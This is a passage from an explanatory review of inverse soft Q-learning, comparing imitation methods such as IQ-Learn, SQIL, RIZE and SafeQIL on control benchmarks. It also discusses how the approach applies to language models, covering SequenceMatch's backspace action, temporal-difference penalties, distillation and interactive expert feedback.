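| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

With 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn matched the expert on the Atari game Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, its scores were three to seven times those of methods such as SQIL.

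*SQIL* reports that its method beat behavioural cloning and was competitive with GAIL in experiments on four image-based games and three tasks with simpler observations. But Garg and colleagues found SQIL uncompetitive on MuJoCo with a single demonstration and left it out of their table.

*RIZE* tested its method on five MuJoCo tasks and on Hammer, in which a simulated hand drives in a nail, using either 3 or 10 expert trajectories and five random seeds. RIZE had the best average scores, and only IQ-Learn and CSIL, which starts from a policy trained by behavioural cloning, were competitive with it overall. But on Hammer, behavioural cloning did better than IQ-Learn, SQIL and LS-IQ.

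RIZE was also the only method to solve Humanoid. IQ-Learn failed there with up to ten trajectories, although Garg and colleagues had reported 98% of the expert's return from a single trajectory. Training length may explain part of the difference, since RIZE's published learning curves end after 300,000 to 500,000 steps, while Garg and colleagues trained until convergence. RIZE also needed a four-layer policy network for complex tasks and predicts a distribution of returns instead of only their average, so its lead cannot be attributed to adaptive targets alone.

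Newer adversarial methods, including OPT-AIL, also compare well with IQ-Learn. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that its adversarial method outperforms cloning, IQ-Learn and four other methods on eight tasks from the same kind of benchmark. Among offline methods, SPOIL was competitive with the best alternatives and sometimes better than cloning in experiments by Moulin and colleagues.

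SafeQIL's experiments used 40 human demonstrations for each of four driving and navigation tasks. The next table gives average reward, followed by average safety cost. SAC is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that ignores safety, SAC-GAIL replaces the task reward with a discriminator's reward, and VICRL is designed to infer the hidden safety rules.

| Task | SafeQIL | SAC-GAIL | VICRL | SAC | Human |
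|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 5.3 / 34 | 7.2 / 45 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Point Circle | 27.1 / 29 | 11.9 / 34 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Car Button | −3.8 / 70 | 0.1 / 98 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Car Push | −0.6 / 57 | 0.8 / 88 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than SAC-GAIL on every task, but its reward was negative on both car tasks. The human had no violations, and no learner came close to that. The results are averages over three seeds, and the cost on Car Button varied by more than its average.

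Papadopoulos and Vouros also removed the value ceiling on Point Goal. The average cost fell from 34 to 29, while its standard deviation rose from 3 to 14. This suggests the ceiling makes training more consistent, but the result, from three seeds, does not show that it makes the learner safer.

### Why IQ-Learn can beat cloning in practice

Xu and colleagues prove that IQ-Learn reduces to cloning, yet it has beaten cloning in some benchmarks. One possible explanation is that penalising the learner's transitions gives the practical algorithm a partial Bellman constraint. This explanation has the most direct support, since the version with that penalty performs significantly better on continuous control, but the comparison does not show why the penalty helps. *LS-IQ* explains that penalising only expert data caused instability with continuous actions, so the extra penalty might help by reducing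 that instability, even if the learner never needed to rank actions in an unvisited state.

Garg and colleagues found that offline IQ-Learn clearly beat cloning on three small control tasks and matched the expert on one of them, Acrobot, with a single trajectory. The penalty on learner data cannot explain these results because the offline version uses only the expert's transitions. Any advantage must come from the penalty on expert pairs, the network or the training set-up. The advantage is also inconsistent, since cloning beat IQ-Learn on Lunar Lander with one trajectory in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

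Regularisation and tuning are plausible causes, since a little weight decay was enough for cloning to match ValueDICE. No equivalent experiment isolates these factors for IQ-Learn, but its conflicting results on Humanoid show how much the set-up can matter. Garg and colleagues' MuJoCo table also leaves out cloning, so it cannot show that IQ-Learn did better. Well-regularised cloning might have come close to the expert on those tasks too.

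The network's own generalisation between similar states may also help IQ-Learn, but how much is untested. A cloned policy with the same network shares this benefit, so the benefit would explain an advantage over cloning only if IQ-Learn's training made the network generalise better.

Many benchmarks are poorly suited to telling these explanations apart, because a robot that closely follows one complete demonstration rarely enters a state the expert didn't visit. Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn with changed starting states and goals and report that it generalised well, but either the penalty or the network could be responsible.

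*SQIL* describes a useful design for such a test. In a car-racing game, every demonstration starts with the car parallel to the track, but the learner trains from starts with the car turned 90 degrees. The demonstrations don't show how to recover from that position. Running IQ-Learn in this game with and without the penalty on its own transitions, using the same network and tuning, would measure how much the penalty contributes to its performance in states the expert never visited.

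## Language models: text that does not return to a demonstrated prefix

A racing car that starts sideways can turn back onto the track, but a language model has no comparable way to return to its demonstrations. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and researchers usually treat this as a decision process. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt and everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the prefix. The learner therefore knows every transition exactly, without a simulator or practice.

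In the two-step example, this knowledge let a constrained learner rank actions in an unvisited state. It does not help with text, because prefixes form a tree, in which different token sequences never lead to the same prefix. Once a text contains a token that no demonstration has at that point, every continuation contains it, so none reaches a demonstrated prefix again.

### A three-token example

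Suppose there are only two tokens, a and b, every text is three tokens long, and the only demonstration is "aba". With a reward of 1 on recorded pairs and −1 elsewhere, working backwards from the last token gives these scores:

| Prefix | Demonstrated? | Q, write a | Q, write b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | 3 | −3 |
| a | Yes | −2 | 2 |
| b | No | −2 | −2 |
| ab | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| aa, ba or bb | No | −1 | −1 |

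After a wrong first token, both continuations score −2 because their successors are equally bad. Matching occupancies does not distinguish them either, since the learner spends the same amount of time outside the data whatever it writes next.

If the model can end its text early and rewards after the end count as zero, the tie can break in favour of stopping at once, because each further token subtracts a point. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in adversarial training. Negative rewards can teach a model to stop immediately, while positive rewards need careful tuning to keep it from writing for as long as it can.

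A new prompt starts a separate tree, so a table of values learned from other prompts would not help a model answer it. Real language models answer new prompts well because their networks share parameters between prefixes. If a model writes "The capital of France is is", its network probably represents this prefix much like the correct one and so still gives "Paris" a high score. A Bellman equation can pass this score back to earlier tokens, but the score comes from the network's generalisation.

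Wulfmeier and colleagues used a small artificial process to test how much it matters whether an agent can return after a mistake. The agent moved along a row of states towards a goal, and 10% of the time it executed the action it had not chosen. The demonstrations contained no mistakes. When the agent could return to the row after a mistake, IQ-Learn with practice had a success rate over 11% higher than IQ-Learn without practice. Without a way to return, the difference was much smaller and within the margin of error.

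### Adding a backspace

One solution is to change the transitions by giving the model a backspace action that deletes the last token, as *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) does. The model can then return to a demonstrated prefix.

The example shows the effect. Cundy and Ermon discount later steps and treat a finished text as a state that repeats forever. With γ = 0.9 and the same rewards as before, every prefix of the demonstration is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. After a wrong first token b, the scores are:

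| Next action | Without backspace | With backspace |
|---|---|---|
| Write a | −10 | 4.58 |
| Write b | −10 | 4.58 |
| Backspace | – | 8 |

Deleting b gives a reward of −1 and leads back to the empty prefix, so its value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Writing another token first means deleting two tokens later. The Bellman equation still doesn't distinguish between a and b, but it now ranks backspace above both.

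SequenceMatch uses the raw scores that a language model computes for each token as its Q-values. Writing R for the implied reward Q(s,a) − γV(s'), and setting the weight on the entropy bonus to 1, it maximises

E_data[R − R²/4] − ½E_data[V(s) − γV(s')] − ½E_model[V(s) − γV(s')] − ¼E_model[R²],

where E_model is an average over text the model has generated. The first three terms are IQ-Learn's online objective. The last is the penalty on the learner's own transitions that the practical robot algorithms also use, and it is the only term that contains the score of an individual token in an unvisited prefix. Cundy and Ermon prove that a version of their objective based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence reduces to weighted maximum likelihood if there is no backspace and the entropy weight shrinks to zero.

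Ordinary text contains no backspaces, so the model needs examples of how to use them. Cundy and Ermon insert random wrong tokens into the demonstrations, each followed by a backspace, but do not train the model to write the wrong tokens. The demonstrations then include some prefixes with mistakes, so a model trained with plain likelihood can also learn to delete those mistakes. Likelihood training on the same altered data is therefore an important comparison.

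The experiments fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The table shows the averages and their reported uncertainty. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference. The rate of inserted errors was 0.2 for translation and multiplication.

| Task | Likelihood | Likelihood with backspace | SequenceMatch |
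|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, MAUVE | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 0.91 ± 0.02 |
| English to French, BLEU | 31 ± 2 | 34 ± 2 | 36 ± 4 |
| Multiplication, accuracy | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.04 |

SequenceMatch also did better than both alternatives at addition and subtraction in different number bases after training on 5,000 questions. Its advantage was small when the demonstrations contained no inserted errors, because the model then had no examples of backspace. In four test cases, Cundy and Ermon put wrong digits into a partly written answer. The model deleted them each time, though its final answer was not always right.

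On web text, the backspace alone brought no improvement, so the gain must depend on the new objective. That objective adds both a Bellman penalty and training on the model's own text, and no experiment tests them separately. Unlikelihood training, which penalises repetition in text the model generates, reached a MAUVE score of 0.89 with no Bellman term and no backspace, which suggests that training on generated text matters. However, unlikelihood training relies on the assumption that repetition is bad, which does not hold in arithmetic.

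SequenceMatch also slows training. With texts of 1,024 tokens, an average training step took more than five times as long as with likelihood training, mostly because the loss is more complicated and the model has to generate text. Reusing each generated text about eight times kept the slowdown from being larger.

*Non-Monotonic Autoregressive Sequence Model* (2026) develops the idea of deletion with a learned erase token. Its training examples pair the model's own mistakes with correct reference text, and fine-tuning exposes the model to these mistakes without making them more likely. The method uses on-policy data (text from the current model) and an added action, but it is a form of supervised fine-tuning and needs no Bellman equation.

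### Likelihood with a temporal-difference penalty

Wulfmeier and colleagues leave the set of actions unchanged. They rewrite inverse soft Q-learning so that the learner minimises

E_expert[−log π(a|s) + λ(V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s'))²].

The first term is ordinary likelihood training. Since V(s) + log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a), the bracket is the implied reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on it. This is a temporal-difference penalty because it compares the values of successive states.

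The offline version uses only demonstrations, where each successor is the next recorded prefix. Unvisited prefixes therefore do not appear in the objective, and if the scores were stored in a table, those prefixes would keep their initial values. Any benefit has to come from the penalty's effect at demonstrated prefixes, or from how the network generalises from them.

The penalty can make answers more varied than likelihood training does, because it makes the probability of the first token depend on the choices that follow. Suppose half the demonstrated answers to a prompt start with a and continue in four equally common ways, while the other half start with b and are all identical. Likelihood training copies these frequencies, so the answer starting with b has probability ½ and each of the others has probability ⅛. Now suppose γ is 1 and λ is so large that the implied reward must be zero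 on every recorded pair. The prefix a then has a value of log 4, because four endings are possible after it, while b has a value of log 1 = 0. The soft policy therefore chooses a with probability 4/5, and all five answers are equally likely.

Wulfmeier and colleagues did find more variety in their experiments. They fine-tuned Google's T5 models, with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, on news summaries and school mathematics problems. They also fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model, also from Google, on mathematics, summaries of online posts and 285 million examples of English-to-German translation.

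With T5, IQ-Learn brought small gains in accuracy and summary quality over likelihood training, and larger gains in answer diversity. With PaLM 2, it improved on likelihood training in all three tasks, particularly when the model sampled conservatively. Adding an entropy bonus directly to likelihood training worked less well because it tended to make the answers worse. Likelihood training also overfitted badly on the smallest sets of news summaries, but IQ-Learn did not.

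These offline gains are the clearest evidence that the Bellman term helps, because the method adds no actions and uses no generated text. The penalty seems to act as a sequence-level regulariser. The results do not show that it propagates value to unvisited prefixes.

Adding text generated by the model made little further difference to accuracy on the mathematics problems, though it increased diversity considerably. It also slowed training. For the smallest T5 model, generating a batch of text took 443 milliseconds, on top of 189 for an update with likelihood or 196 with IQ-Learn.

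Generated text mattered more for the learned rewards. Wulfmeier and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each answer's total implied reward and a standard quality score. With online IQ-Learn, the correlation was 0.64 for summaries of online posts, 0.43 for translation and only 0.17 for mathematics. With likelihood, it was −0.05, −0.05 and −0.02. They found that generated text was important for consistent correlations across tasks. In translation, a stronger temporal-difference penalty also helped when the amount of generated text stayed the same, so both the penalty and the generated text seem to contribute.

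Yu, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Distillation*, apply inverse soft Q-learning to distillation, where the learner has access to the probability a teacher model gives every token. They handle the large number of possible tokens by calculating the value of a prefix from only the teacher's most likely tokens. In 20 texts from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the seven most likely tokens had at least 90% of the probability on average.

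If the remaining tokens have a total probability of p under the teacher, Yu and colleagues prove that the restriction lowers the optimal soft Q-values of those tokens by at most

γ/(1−γ) × log(1/p).

With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1 for p = 0.99 and 10 for p = 0.9. The restriction keeps the arbitrary scores of implausible tokens out of the Bellman targets, but it does not create a path back to a demonstrated prefix.

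### Rewards for the model's own text

Li and colleagues, who proved that ordinary fine-tuning matches unpenalised IQ-Learn on text, use this result to improve a model after fine-tuning. They save a copy of the model halfway through and define the reward for a token as

log π_final(a|s) − log π_halfway(a|s).

A token's reward is positive if the second half of training made it more likely. The model then generates its own answers, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm makes a token more likely when the rewards from that token onward add up to a high total. Using only the final model's log-probabilities as rewards would favour short answers, because each token's log-probability is zero or negative. Subtracting the halfway model's log-probabilities reduces this bias.

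In one example, Li and colleagues changed the overtime rate in a worked answer from the correct 1.2 to 2.2. The reward was low at the wrong digit, while the rewards for most other tokens changed little. In tests on four pretrained models with 100,000 prompts and demonstrations, the method consistently outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on instruction-following benchmarks.

The initial fine-tuning contains no Bellman constraint, so the improvement comes from the second stage, in which the model learns from its own text. This stage also depends on the network's generalisation. If the scores were stored in a table, fine-tuning would leave those at unvisited prefixes unchanged, so each token there would have the same probability under both copies and the reward would be zero.

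*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related approach that trains a reward to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own text, while the model learns to imitate the demonstrations more closely. Here too, on-policy data reveal which of the model's outputs differ from the expert's.

### Expert answers during a chain of thought

The tree argument assumes that the reward depends on whether a prefix was demonstrated, but in many tasks the true reward does not. A model that writes "5 × 12 = 50, no, 60" never returns to a demonstrated prefix, but it can still reach the correct answer. After "50", the expert's true Q-function would be higher for "no" than for a token that continues with the wrong number.

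Viano and colleagues study tasks in which a model writes a chain of thought (a series of reasoning steps) and then a final answer. A checker gives the whole response a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, but the learner does not see these rewards during training.

Because the transitions are known, one can treat the whole response as a single action. An earlier method by Joshi and colleagues takes this approach, learning a reward from demonstrations and repeatedly searching for the response with the highest reward. Even with ten possible tokens and 20 steps, there are 10^20 responses to search. The method also has to keep a weight for every candidate reward function.

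OVI, Viano and colleagues' interactive algorithm, instead works on one token position at a time. The expert supplies the next token for prefixes the model has written. In the example, this replaces the search over 10^20 responses with 20 stages that each compare ten tokens per prefix. The reduction is exponential in response length.

This efficiency depends on several assumptions:

- The class of Q-functions contains the expert's Q-function at every token position. This is more demanding than assuming a class that contains the final reward.
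- The expert can answer in prefixes that the learner wrote.
- At each stage, the learner can efficiently find the function in the class that scores the expert's tokens highest relative to its own.

Viano and colleagues compare the first assumption to having a network that can represent a process reward model, which scores partial solutions instead of only final answers. The second corresponds to on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model gives feedback on text the student wrote. They present their theorem as a reason both techniques help in practice, but have not tested OVI on language models.

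OVI's training objective contains no Bellman error. The expert's Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation for the true reward, so the assumption about the class gives the learner some information about later steps. But the learner relies on the expert's answers to learn how to continue after its own mistakes. In the three-token example, a single expert answer after the prefix b would break the tie that the Bellman constraint leaves.
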